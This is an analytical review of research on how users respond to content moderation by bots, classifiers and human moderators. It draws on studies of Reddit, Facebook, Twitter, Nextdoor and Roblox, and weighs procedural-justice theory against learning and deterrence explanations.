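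Another possible reading of Zhou and colleagues' result does not involve machines. According to the relational model of authority, people are hurt by signs that their group thinks little of them. A named volunteer may just be in a bad mood, but a team account seems to speak for the forum, so its message may sound like everyone's verdict. If so, people would withdraw most after hearing from the team account because its judgment carries the most weight, even though no particular person has made it. Researchers could distinguish the two readings by asking people who they thought had judged them and whether they believed anyone would listen to an appeal.

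The difference may also be too small to need a theory. Self-censorship was only 0.013 higher after removals by team accounts than after removals by personal ones, while the gap between personal accounts and bots was 0.072. Team accounts appeared in 1,559 subreddits and personal accounts in 7,964, so the subreddits that use team accounts may differ in other ways. With millions of messages, even a difference this small is statistically significant, but it could still come from which subreddits use team accounts.

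### The wording of the message

Zhou and colleagues examined how the wording of explanations was related to what people did next. They counted different kinds of words in the messages, such as pronouns, numbers and words for positive feelings. They then reduced the counts to 32 features of style using principal component analysis, a method for finding measures that tend to rise and fall together. They did not directly test whether style matters less in messages from software than in messages from people, as we might expect if software feels impersonal.

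Warm, sociable wording in removal messages was associated with less resistance, as were many adjectives and few negatives such as "not" or "never". Long messages and messages that cited numbers about the community were associated with more resistance, and the relationship for numbers was one of the strongest. Messages that combined "you" and "we" with cheerful words were associated with more resistance but slightly less self-censorship, so people who received them tended to stay and keep having posts removed.

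Zhou and colleagues summarise the pattern as warm messages working better than formal, authoritative ones, but not all of their components fit that summary. One component associated with more resistance has high values for messages full of pronouns and low values for analytical prose, so chatty messages seem to have done badly there. Moderators also chose what to write, so the coefficients may not reflect the effect of the messages alone. A volunteer may write at length because the person has already argued with them, in which case the length would be a result of the conflict.

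The researchers next asked whether wording worked differently for different violations. They compared five types of violation with account issues for each combination of the 32 features and three outcomes, a total of 480 tests. About 24 of these would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the share of false discoveries, which left 33 significant differences.

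Messages that linked their reasons with conjunctions were associated with less resistance and more compliance for formatting mistakes than for account issues. This makes sense, because users can follow an explanation to fix formatting but cannot make an account older. Long messages were associated with much more resistance when the complaint was about a post's quality. Zhou and colleagues call this an "irony of effort", since the moderators who took the most trouble got the worst response.

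Their main conclusion about serious violations is harder to accept. They write that harmful posts are "stoppable but not easily changeable", meaning that a message may drive the person away but will rarely get them to post within the rules. For example, they say emphatic, negative messages about what the person did increased self-censorship after harmful posts and had little effect on compliance or resistance. Their appendix tables show the opposite, because the increase in self-censorship is not significant after the correction, while the decrease in resistance and the increase in compliance are.

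Only six of the 33 surviving differences concern compliance. Three of these involve harmful content, and in all three the wording was associated with more compliance than it was for account issues. Wording may therefore matter more after serious violations than after trivial ones, but the evidence is thin because only about 131,000 of the 11.8 million messages concerned harmful content and the sender wasn't assigned at random. Even so, a platform that stopped explaining its decisions to people who post harmful material would be relying on a conclusion that the paper's tables contradict.

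### An earlier comparison

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) compared explanations from bots and people on Reddit before Zhou and colleagues did. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter*, they used a sample of 32 million posts to study what happens after a removal explanation. They sorted the explanations by topic and found that many taught community norms. They then used regression models, which hold other factors constant, to relate explanations to what people posted later and whether moderators removed it.

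People who received an explanation for a post's removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators did not reduce later removals significantly more than explanations from bots.

This result doesn't conflict with the impersonality advantage, because the two concern different outcomes. Jhaver and colleagues measured repeat violations, while the later study, by Zhou and colleagues, found its large differences in how much people went on posting. The later study also found no advantage for bots on repeat violations, so the two broadly agree. A bot's message appears to teach the rule about as well as a volunteer's. Only the later study has evidence that people also feel more welcome to stay after hearing from a bot.

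The earlier result is what we would expect if people follow rules after a sanction mainly because they have learned them. If they complied out of respect for the moderator, an explanation from a person should have had more effect than one from a bot, at least when the person was courteous. If they complied out of fear, an explanation should have added little, because people who got no explanation also lost their posts. But the lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that bots and people are equally effective, and moderators in 2019 also chose which removals to explain personally.

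More recent research also suggests that users learn from removals. Liangfei Qiu and a coauthor studied more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits, according to the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business. After a removal, people broke fewer rules, and their later posts earned more votes. Both effects were stronger when the person received an explanation. Qiu contrasts removals with bans, which often cause resentment and defiance, and suggests that people learn from a removal because they can still post.

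Removal explanations on Reddit often appear as public comments, so other members may learn from them too. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied this in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), using 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of the large subreddits r/askreddit and r/science. People who had seen someone else's removal explanation later posted more than similar people who had not.

The person whose post was removed may, however, dislike having an audience. Members of the support forum for Discourse, a program for running online forums, discussed the 2019 paper in the thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*. One experienced administrator said that people hate being moderated and hate public shaming even more. He preferred to correct members privately, since those who took offence could cause trouble for years. This is only one administrator's anecdote about his own forum,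 but it suggests that some of the sting of a removal comes from other people seeing it, which a bot's public notice does not prevent.

### When impersonal enforcement feels wrong

Most people on a large subreddit are strangers, but in groups whose members know each other, impersonal enforcement may be a drawback. For *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in India who ran WhatsApp groups, ranging from families and friends to a housing society and large university classes. Each administrator first used Meta's chatbot to draft rules for their group, then saw mock-up screens in which the chatbot reported violations and offered to warn the offender, privately or in front of the group.

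Administrators of close groups mostly wanted to warn members themselves. They thought a message from software would feel impersonal and lack the warmth needed to correct someone they knew. One, who ran a small group of friends, said that if he let the AI write to a friend, "it will be more of an AI censorship". Some thought even written rules were out of place, and another administrator expected his friends to mock him for posting any.

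Among friends, the problem with an automated message is that it involves no personal judgment. A friend who writes "could you delete that?" shows that the friendship can survive the complaint. If a chatbot writes instead, the offender may conclude that the friend didn't want to talk to them. The relational model predicts this reaction in people who see the use of software as part of how an authority treats them, and the prediction seems more likely to hold in closer groups.

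Some administrators of formal groups worried instead that a chatbot's neutral tone would make a warning seem weak or insincere, and they thought people would take a personal message from the administrator more seriously. They also wanted to hear what the offender had meant before acting. In procedural justice terms, they wanted to give voice to the people they might punish.

Others welcomed the software, mainly because it would spare them from correcting members themselves. A woman who ran a large, mostly male group of computer science students said some of the men posted adult jokes against the rules. She would rather have an AI warn the ones she did not know, because they might harass her if she did it herself. A few administrators of close groups also liked the idea of a chatbot as the "bad cop", for instance when the offender was an elderly relative who might feel disrespected if a younger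 person corrected them.

These administrators apparently expected offenders to blame the software, or at least to blame the administrators less. This is the impersonality explanation from the enforcer's side, and it may be a good reason to use bots whatever their effect on compliance. Volunteers may be willing to keep moderating longer if they do not have to face angry members.

The interviews are limited as evidence about people who are sanctioned, because all 20 participants ran groups and none spoke as a member who had received a warning from a chatbot. They reacted to pictures of a feature in sessions of about an hour, and all were between 20 and 40 years old with at least some college education. An administrator who believes that a friend would resent an automated warning may be right, or may just dislike the idea of sending one. Offenders might prefer a short note from a chatbot to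 an awkward conversation with a relative.

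## Facebook: what happens after a classifier deletes a comment

Reddit's bots and volunteers remove different posts by different people, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in later behaviour comes from the bots. The narrower question of whether a sanction from software changes what people do at all is easier to answer with data from Facebook. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million public comments that adults in the United States wrote in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta.

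A classifier scored each comment for how likely it was to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, and other people could see it only by changing their settings to show all comments. If the score passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment immediately and warned its author. Authors who had already broken the rules once recently also could not post for a day.

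### Comparing comments on either side of a threshold

People whose comments Facebook deletes probably write more threats than other people, so comparing the two groups would show little about the effects of deletion. A randomised experiment would solve this problem, but Facebook would have to leave some threats online, and malicious users might exploit that.

The deletion threshold offers a substitute for a randomized experiment. Suppose Facebook deletes comments that score above 0.90. A comment scoring 0.901 is hardly different from one scoring 0.899, but Facebook deletes only the first. If people whose comments scored just above the threshold then behave differently from people whose comments scored just below it, deletion is the likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

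Few comments score almost exactly at the threshold, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used each person's first comment scoring within 0.05 of it and gave the closest ones the most weight. They fitted a line on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. A wider band supplies more data but includes comments that differ more. The results held when they varied the width slightly.

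The threshold did not settle every case. Facebook deleted some lower-scoring comments, for instance after a user reported them, and other systems spared some higher-scoring ones. The design is therefore "fuzzy", because crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion without taking it from 0 to 100%. To allow for this, the researchers divided one jump by another:

$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{\text{jump in later behaviour at the threshold}}{\text{jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold}}$$

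The figures in this example are invented to match the study's main result. Suppose the chance of deletion jumps from 10% to 70% at the threshold, and the average number of later violations falls from 0.23 to 0.16. Dividing −0.07 by 0.60 gives about −0.117. The division is necessary because the threshold changed whether a comment was deleted in only six cases out of ten, and those six must account for the whole fall.

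This method works only if nothing else changes at the threshold. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on people's behaviour before the comment, which deletion could not have affected, and found no significant jumps. They also found no cluster of comments just under the threshold. Such a cluster might have meant people were adjusting their wording to avoid deletion.

The estimate applies only to comments near the threshold, which are the least clear-cut of those Facebook deleted because of the classifier. Meta estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and the share is probably higher near a threshold. Many people in the study whose comments were deleted may therefore have disagreed with the decision. Meta has since raised its thresholds in the United States to reduce mistakes, so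 the effect may differ for comments it deletes today.

### Fewer violations, and for a time fewer comments

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted people's comments and posts, and also "interventions", meaning later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. In the week after a comment that scored just below the deletion threshold, people on average wrote 13 comments and had 0.23 interventions. The table shows how deletion changed these counts for first offenders, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

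| Days after the comment | Change in interventions | Change in comments |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) |
| 14 | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) |
| 21 | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) |
| 28 | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) |

In the first week, deletion cut interventions by about half and commenting by about a third. People who write fewer comments have fewer chances to break a rule, so some of the improvement is self-censorship. By a rough calculation, the rate of interventions fell by about a quarter, from 1.8 per hundred comments to 1.3. More than half of the first week's improvement may have come from people writing less.

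The researchers conclude that people gradually went back to commenting as before but continued to break fewer rules. The figures only partly support this. Each row of the table counts everything since the deleted comment, so the 28-day total includes the first week. If deletion had kept preventing 0.117 interventions a week, the total would have reached about 0.47 after four weeks, but it levelled off at about 0.19. People did not later make up for the violations they had skipped, but most of the reduction came in the first week.

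The recovery in commenting is also uncertain. The 28-day estimate is not statistically significant, but its interval ranges from ten fewer comments to six more, so the loss could have been larger than in the first week. By day 28, the sample had shrunk from 162,149 people to 60,175.

Repeat offenders, who also served the one-day suspension, had 0.107 fewer interventions in the first week and 0.277 fewer over 28 days. These counts exclude the suspension itself. Commenting did not fall significantly over any period, though the estimates for this smaller group are imprecise.

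### What other people in the thread did

In threads with 20 comments or fewer, deleting a comment also reduced later interventions in the thread by 0.946, compared with an average of about 1.5, and later comments by about 13, compared with an average of 28. Interventions still fell by 0.876 when the researchers left out the person whose comment was deleted. In longer threads they found no clear effect, perhaps because fewer people see any one comment.

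Facebook had not sanctioned the other participants and gave them no sign that a comment had ever been there, so they cannot have been afraid of punishment, learned a rule or come to accept Facebook's authority. The likely explanation is that they didn't see the threat and so didn't reply to it.

The same mechanism may explain some of the change in the sanctioned authors' behavior. Their later comments include any they write in the same argument, and an author whose threat has been deleted gets fewer angry replies to answer.

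On Reddit, which leaves a "[removed]" notice in place of a removed comment, users seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed as well as from having their own removed, according to Alsup's *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (2026).

### Why hiding a comment did nothing

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author or the thread. Among first offenders, it changed interventions in the first week by 0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. The sample of 723,278 people was large enough to detect an effect a quarter the size of deletion's.

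Facebook hides comments at a lower classifier score than it deletes them, and hiding might do more to change users' behavior at a higher score. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, offer a simpler explanation for why hiding doesn't change behavior. They point out that Facebook tells authors when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one, and people cannot respond to a sanction they don't know about.

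Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the first trial, software hid comments that a member had reported and that a model predicted moderators would remove. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, because many people had read them before anyone reported them. In the second, software scored posts and comments as soon as members wrote them and kept offensive ones out of the newsfeed, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter significantly changed how often members visited, how much they read or wrote, or how much offensive material they posted.

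These trials support the explanation less directly than they seem to, because the researchers randomly chose whose feeds to filter, not whose posts to hide, and so tested the effect of seeing less abuse. Members also posted so few offensive comments that the number might have had to fall by roughly half for the researchers to detect the change, given the smallest effect they say they could reliably detect. They note that nobody has yet tested hiding a post and telling its author.

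### Fear, learning or acceptance

If the warning is what changed people's behaviour, it may have worked through fear, learning or acceptance. Repeat offenders had presumably been warned before and had less to learn from another warning, but interventions against them fell by about as much in the first week as those against first offenders. This is slight evidence for fear, especially as repeat offenders had just served a suspension. However, they may have broken more rules to begin with, in which case the same fall would be proportionally smaller.

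The Facebook data provide no evidence about whether people accepted the deletions. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not measure attitudes or ask people who they thought had deleted their comment. They also had no comparison group whose comments had been deleted by a person, so they could not test whether the impersonal nature of the sanction makes people respond better.

The results count against the worry that automated deletion generally provokes people into breaking more rules. Other sanctions sometimes seem to backfire. Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026) describes a study of 34,258 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In the six weeks after a first temporary ban ended, users posted about 12.7 more answers than the researchers would have expected without the ban, and the answers were shorter, more negative and less relevant.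 But users who had received badges or other recognition from Zhihu posted less after a ban and wrote better answers. The relational model of authority could explain this, since people who already know a group values them have less reason to take a sanction as rejection.

### When evasion looks like compliance

In the Facebook study, as in most research on repeat violations, the platform's own systems largely determine which later comments count as violations. Someone who has learned to phrase a threat in a way the classifier misses therefore looks the same as someone who has stopped making threats.

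People do adapt in this way. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) recounts that after Instagram blocked searches for 17 tags that promoted eating disorders, users invented variants of the tags and used them more often than the originals. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined the chat histories of players on the gaming platform whose messages the filter had masked, and found them changing their wording to get past it.

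Evasion may not be difficult on Facebook either, since by the company's own figures its automated moderation in the European Union misses about half of rule-breaking posts. The check for comments clustered under the threshold can't rule out evasion, because it covers only the comment that led to the sanction, not the ones people wrote after the warning had given them a reason to be careful.

The Facebook data cover public comments, so someone who continued an argument in a private group or from a second account would appear to have stopped.

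*In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) shows that second accounts can hide reoffending. The researchers randomly gave 511,304 Roblox users a suspension of one hour or one day after their first violation in a month. Roblox links accounts it believes belong to the same person, so the researchers could count violations by person. While the one-day suspensions were still in force, users serving them reoffended 33% less than users whose one-hour suspensions had ended. The reduction would have been 100% if they had been unable to play at all, so many had probably switched to another account. A study that followed only the suspended accounts would have found no violations during the suspension.

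Gleason and colleagues also counted reports from other players, who may recognise a disguised insult that a filter misses. Over the 26 days of the experiment, people with the longer suspension had 4.6% fewer reports against them and were 6.7% less likely to reoffend, so evading the filter probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the gap in reoffending narrowed to 3.1% after 21 days. The count includes the suspension itself, so the longer suspension may have postponed many violations without preventing them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not use reports from other users as a separate measure.

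### When human moderators delete the comment

Human moderators are harder to fool with a misspelling than a classifier is. Srinivasan and colleagues studied r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their opinions. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. They usually replied with the reason and explained how to appeal, and a third removal within six months led to a temporary ban.

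These moderators didn't score comments, so the researchers had no threshold to use and relied on delays in removal instead. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some people kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers compared each person's last comment before the removal with their first one after it.

Commenters might simply have calmed down by then, so the researchers matched each one with another commenter whose rule-breaking comment had been up for just as long but had not yet been removed. This gave 775 pairs for comments in other discussions and 1,139 for comments in the discussion where the removal took place. In both settings, commenters were less likely to break a rule in their next comment after a moderator removed the earlier one, while the matched commenters showed no such improvement.

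In a simpler comparison of people's ten comments before and after a removal, people swore less afterward and more often won the forum's award for changing someone's mind. The matched comparison gave no good evidence that the removal had caused either change, which suggests that people had partly recovered from a bad moment. But it covers only the next comment, and only people who stayed and kept the same account. People who'd had a comment removed left the forum at somewhat higher rates than other members.

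Deletion therefore reduced violations whether software or volunteers did it, but the two effect sizes can't be compared. The volunteer study measured the next comment in a debating forum, while the Facebook study measured weeks of activity under a rule against threats. Neither study's method would work for the other, because software acts too quickly for the matched comparison and volunteers don't score comments. A platform could compare the two directly by taking comments near a single threshold, randomly sending some to a human reviewer, and telling each author whether software or a person made the decision.

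## Facebook and Twitter: does feeling fairly treated reduce repeat violations?

Facebook's records of deleted comments show what people did next but not what they thought of the decision. To measure both, Tom Tyler, Matthew Katsaros and other researchers at Yale Law School ask people whom a platform has recently sanctioned how fair the process was, then use the platform's logs to see who breaks the rules again. Tyler argues that fair treatment makes an authority legitimate and that people obey legitimate authorities. If he is right, people who felt fairly treated should break the rules again less often.

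### A survey and an experiment on Facebook

Tyler, Katsaros, Tracey Meares and Sudhir Venkatesh published two such studies of Facebook in 2021. For the first, they surveyed people whose posts Facebook had recently removed and linked their answers to each person's violations before and after the survey. People who felt fairly treated were less likely to break the rules later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier violations. According to SMGI, the Yale initiative that Katsaros directs, this held for different types of violation, including nudity and harassment.

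A survey like this can't show that fair treatment changed anyone's behaviour, because people who already respected Facebook's rules may have rated the process more kindly and followed the rules anyway. The second study was an experiment in which a randomly chosen group of users received a message with a short lesson about Facebook's rules in the week after a removal, while a control group received nothing. Those who got the message broke fewer rules afterwards and submitted fewer appeals. SMGI describes the gain in rule-following as "small but significant".

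Because recipients were chosen at random, the message very probably caused the difference, but it's harder to say why. Tyler's group meant it to convey that Facebook's procedures were fair, but it also taught people the rules. Recipients may have thought better of Facebook, or they may simply have learned what it prohibits. A second message within a week may also have reminded them that Facebook was watching. Comparing them with a control group that received nothing can't separate these explanations. That would have required another group that received only the rules, and a measure of how fair each group thought Facebook was afterwards.

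The randomised result is good evidence that a message after a sanction can reduce repeat violations, but the idea that perceived fairness explains the reduction still depends on the survey.

The fall in appeals is also ambiguous, since some people may have accepted the decision once they understood the rule, and others may have thought an appeal was hopeless. Fewer appeals save a platform money either way, but appeals are the main way sanctioned users get a hearing.

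### Asking rule-breakers on Twitter

Katsaros and colleagues then ran a similar survey on Twitter. Twitter paid for much of the study and had Katsaros and Meares under contract as part-time advisers.

People were eligible for the survey if they used Twitter from a mainly English-speaking country and had, in the previous 30 days, posted a tweet that broke its rules on hateful conduct, abusive behaviour or the promotion of suicide and self-harm. These three rules accounted for 74% of the content Twitter removed in the second half of 2020. Twitter showed an invitation to 186,405 of the 235,626 eligible accounts. Most of the others had probably not logged in or were no longer active. Of those invited, 10,487 people (5.6%) started the survey and 6,385 finished it.

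Twitter made these users acknowledge the violation and delete the tweet themselves before they could use Twitter again. Within 90 days of the survey, 22% of the respondents broke a rule again: 16% once, 4% twice and 2% three times or more.

A quarter of the respondents either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure, although Twitter had notified all of them of a violation within the past month. When the researchers asked why they had posted the offending tweet, 32.8% said they had thought it was appropriate, 18.5% said they had been defending themselves or someone else, and about one in ten said they had lost their temper. Only 1.6% said they had wanted to hurt someone.

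Katsaros and colleagues conclude, as Venkatesh and colleagues had argued, that much rule-breaking comes from lack of awareness rather than malice. That is probably true of many people, but the survey answers exaggerate it, because malicious users had little reason to fill in a survey for Twitter and even less to admit their intentions. Thinking a tweet appropriate is also different from not knowing the rule, since a person can know that Twitter bans abuse and think their own insult was fair comment.

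The respondents mostly thought the process had been unfair. The table gives their average agreement with seven statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The other columns give each answer's correlation with a separate question about whether the whole process was fair, and with whether the person broke a rule again. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

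| Statement | Average rating | Relation to overall fairness | Relation to repeat violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter treated me with respect | 2.51 | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| I understand why Twitter asked me to remove my tweet | 2.57 | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| Twitter considers my feedback about the rules | 2.02 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| Twitter considered my point of view | 1.63 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Twitter clearly explained its decision | 2.53 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
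| Twitter treats everyone the same | 1.87 | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| Twitter gave me a chance to give my point of view | 1.88 | 0.42 | −0.03 |

### From fairness to repeat violations

Katsaros and colleagues combined the seven answers into one fairness score and used it in a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which one variable can affect another through a third. In their model, the fairness score and agreement with the decision both predict overall fairness, which predicts repeat violations.

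Among people who agreed with the decision to the same degree, those one standard deviation higher on the fairness score were about half a standard deviation higher on overall fairness (standardised coefficient 0.52). The corresponding coefficient for agreement with the decision was 0.35. Neither the fairness score nor agreement with the decision was significantly related to repeat violations except through overall fairness.

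The link between overall fairness and repeat violations is much weaker. The coefficient is −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in its diagram of the same model. It is −0.06 in a second version of the model that adds how much people value safety and free speech. Repeat violation has a standard deviation of about 0.42, so one standard deviation more perceived fairness was associated with a drop of two to three percentage points in the chance of breaking a rule again, from 22% to 19% or 20%.

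Multiplying the coefficients along the chain gives the relation of each starting point to repeat violations:

$$\text{fairness score: } 0.52 \times (-0.07) \approx -0.036 \qquad \text{agreement: } 0.35 \times (-0.07) \approx -0.025$$

Katsaros and colleagues take the gap between 0.52 and 0.35 as strong support for their hypothesis that fairness has more to do with repeat violations than agreement does. But the gap mostly concerns how people form opinions about fairness, and the corresponding gap for behaviour is only about 0.01. A regression in the paper's appendix is better evidence because it relates both measures to repeat violations at once. In that regression, each extra point on the five-point fairness score was associated with a 2.8 percentage point lower chance of reoffending, while agreement with the decision had no significant association.

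The comparison still somewhat favours fairness, because an average of seven answers is steadier than the single question about agreement, and steadier measures tend to show stronger relations. One of the seven statements, "I understand why Twitter asked me to remove my tweet", also comes close to measuring whether users thought the decision made sense. In a survey experiment with American Facebook users, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) found that agreement with the outcome mattered most.

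The whole model explains only 3% of the variance in repeat violations. Because earlier violations and perceived fairness were nearly unrelated, squaring their coefficients gives a rough estimate of how much variance each explains. Earlier violations, with a coefficient of 0.13, explain about 1.7%, and perceived fairness explains at most 0.5%.

A low percentage is normal when predicting whether a particular person will do something over three months, and a policy can be worthwhile even if it explains little of the variation between people. But these numbers don't fit a theory in which legitimacy is the main reason people follow the rules. How much people valued feeling safe on Twitter was at least as closely related to repeat violations as the fairness of the process, and the company can hardly change that value with a notice. People who cared more about free speech reoffended slightly more.

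### Respect without a person

Feeling respected was the item most closely tied to overall fairness, although nobody from Twitter had spoken to the respondents. This surprised Katsaros and colleagues, because researchers had mostly studied respect in face-to-face encounters, such as those with the police. They suggest that people may feel disrespected because nobody from the platform speaks to them directly.

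One TikTok user's experience, described in New Public's *Social media punishment does not need to be a Kafkaesque nightmare*, makes this easy to believe. The user mostly watched videos and rarely interacted with anyone. When they asked about a sanction, they received a form message that cited only a "Youth Safety and Well-Being policy." They could not tell whether they were being accused of something horrendous, and felt disrespected and helpless.

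Under the relational theory of authority, this would be because people read the form message as a sign of their low standing. Alternatively, respondents may have agreed or disagreed with every favourable statement about Twitter according to whether they like it. All seven items had sizeable relations with overall fairness, as one would expect if they were partly measuring a single general attitude. A question about respect may reflect that attitude especially strongly, because the notice gave respondents so little else to judge respect by.

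Users' existing views of a platform could create a link between perceived fairness and compliance. Suppose one user thinks censors run Twitter and another is glad that somebody keeps order there. After identical notices, the first will probably call the process unfair and tweet something similar a month later, and the second will probably do neither. The survey would then show perceived fairness predicting compliance, although the notice had changed nothing.

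Katsaros and colleagues controlled for violations in the previous six months, which helps, but most of the sample had few violations, so two people with the same record could still have very different attitudes. They acknowledge that a survey at one point in time shows only associations, but they also write that the study makes clear that "procedural justice is effective in online platform environments", a stronger claim than such a survey can support.

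The low response rate (5.6%) adds to the uncertainty, because those who answered may have been angrier than other rule-breakers or more attached to Twitter. This wouldn't necessarily distort the relation between perceived fairness and behaviour, but nobody can check whether it did.

The study also didn't measure how much people tweeted after the sanction, so its results can't distinguish self-censorship from compliance. If people who felt unfairly treated left more often, the survey would understate the benefit of fair treatment that Tyler's theory predicts, because those who stayed had more opportunities to break a rule.

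### No clear effect on Nextdoor

Katsaros, Tyler and Caroline Nobo tried the approach again on Nextdoor. According to *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of course notes on their 2025 paper, they surveyed 1,004 people whose posts had been removed and 2,536 who had reported someone else's, and followed them for three months. Perceived fairness didn't significantly predict whether Nextdoor would remove another of a person's posts (coefficient −0.032, p = 0.532).

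The Nextdoor result appears to contradict the Twitter result, but the sample was too small to establish that. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.10, so the true coefficient could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.07. Twitter's −0.05 and −0.07 are well within that range. The model also fitted the data poorly, and about a third of the people with removed posts did not remember any removal, so their answers can only have reflected their general opinion of Nextdoor.

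The weaker effect on Nextdoor still fits poorly with the relational theory. Nextdoor's members sign up under their real names and addresses, and volunteers from the neighbourhood vote on whether to remove a post. If fair treatment matters because it shows people where they stand in a group, it should matter more among neighbours than among strangers on Twitter. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that volunteer moderators, offline relationships and the seriousness of local disputes might explain the difference, but it isn't obvious why any of these would weaken the effect.

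People who thought Nextdoor's process was fair visited the site slightly more often in the following months (a coefficient of 0.047) and reported more posts by others. They may have been more attached to Nextdoor to begin with, though the researchers controlled for earlier visits and reports. If fair treatment keeps people on a platform, a count of repeat violations misses that benefit.

### The case for fairer notices anyway

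People who favour procedural justice have good replies to these doubts. Their strongest evidence is the Facebook experiment, because neither prior attitudes nor a self-selected sample can explain a difference between randomly chosen groups. The survey relation also appeared on both Facebook and Twitter. And they don't claim that fairness replaces other measures, since SMGI recommends it as one part of a wider strategy.

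Their other main reply is that rewriting notices costs little compared with hiring reviewers, because platforms already send a notice with most sanctions, and in Europe the law requires one. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports that the rate of notices rose 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram between 2024 and 2025.

An easy change can be worth making even if its effect is small. If a better notice raised everyone's fairness score by half a point, and the estimate from the Twitter regression were causal, the share of people reoffending would fall by 1.4 percentage points. Among the 235,626 eligible accounts, that would be about 3,300 fewer repeat offenders in three months. Both assumptions are generous, particularly the first, because nobody has shown that rewording a notice raises the score that much.

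Even if legitimacy had no effect on compliance, clear notices could reduce violations by teaching the rule to the many people who didn't know it. Jhaver and colleagues' findings on Reddit fit this well. SMGI reports their estimate that requiring explanations for every removal could cut later removals by 20%. Substantial comments worked better than the short tags that some moderators attach to a removed post. The argument over legitimacy therefore matters less for whether platforms should explain themselves than for what they should write. If notices work by teaching the rule, they should identify the offending words and the rule. If they work through legitimacy, then courtesy, the reasons behind the rule and a real hearing matter as well, and should improve compliance even among people who already knew the rule.

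### Warnings and lessons in practice

Platforms have tested related ideas, but mostly haven't published enough to settle whether feeling fairly treated reduces repeat violations. Twitter described a prompt that asked people to reconsider a reply before sending it if software had flagged it as potentially harmful. In early tests, more than a third of people who saw the prompt reconsidered, and after one prompt people wrote on average 11% fewer offensive replies. "We found that most people want to comply", said Anita Butler, Twitter's design director, who thought many did not know the rules.

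The prompt came before any sanction, and the person could still send the reply. It probably worked by making people pause or by teaching them what others would find offensive. It shows that a message from software can change behaviour without human involvement in the individual case. Meta later built a similar feature, "post-time friction", which warns people about a likely violation before the company takes action against them.

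Meta has also changed its penalties so that people with a few minor violations get explanations before it restricts their posting, partly because it sometimes removes content by mistake (*How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, 2023). Meta says that explaining helps prevent repeat offending. Facebook and Instagram now also let people clear a first, less serious strike by completing a short lesson on the rule. Turner (2025) reports in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that more than 7.1 million Facebook users became eligible for this option in three months, and 80% of those who started the lesson finished it.

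Those numbers measure only whether people finished the lesson, and finishing it removes the strike. A randomised comparison with people who had to wait for their strike to expire would show whether the lesson reduces violations. The other recent field trials don't fill this gap. The Roblox trial varied the length of a suspension and the 2026 Nextdoor trial varied what members could see, but neither changed what sanctioned people were told about the reason for the sanction.

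### What a notice from software can say

Twitter's survey respondents did not know whether software or a person had judged their tweet, so the study can't show whether people find automated enforcement fairer. Respondents judged Twitter's respect, explanations and consistency from a standard notice, which can read the same in either case. A standard message also reduced violations on Facebook. Neither effect seems to require a personal encounter, so automated notices may be able to produce both.

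Telling people that software made the decision might raise their ratings of consistency, on which Twitter scored only 1.87 out of 5, if they assume that machines treat everyone alike. They might equally take it as proof that nobody had considered their point of view, on which Twitter scored lowest, at 1.63. The two effects could cancel out, and only an experiment that varied the label could show which is larger.

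In 2021, Meta began an experiment in which it told some Facebook users whether technology or a content reviewer had made the decision about their post. It planned to check whether the label helped users understand who had made the decision, and whether repeat violations and appeals increased (Meta, 2021). These data would test the impersonality explanation. Based on its findings, Meta decided to introduce the new notices, starting with a pilot in France in 2022.

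Meta probably would not have gone ahead if the label had caused a large rise in repeat violations, but a small rise, a small fall or no change would all fit its decision. *Psychology of Content Moderation* notes that Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler have called for the company to release the results. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had recommended telling users when automation acts against them. The Board recorded that Meta reported doing so but published no evidence of it.

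A notice explaining an automated decision is more useful if it names the exact part of the rule that a post broke, but Meta (2022) says its review systems are often most accurate about the broad policy. A system may correctly classify a post as hate speech but misidentify the kind. The company argued that a specific but mistaken explanation could be worse than a correct, vaguer one. A mistaken explanation would presumably also reduce the trust that fuller notices are supposed to earn.

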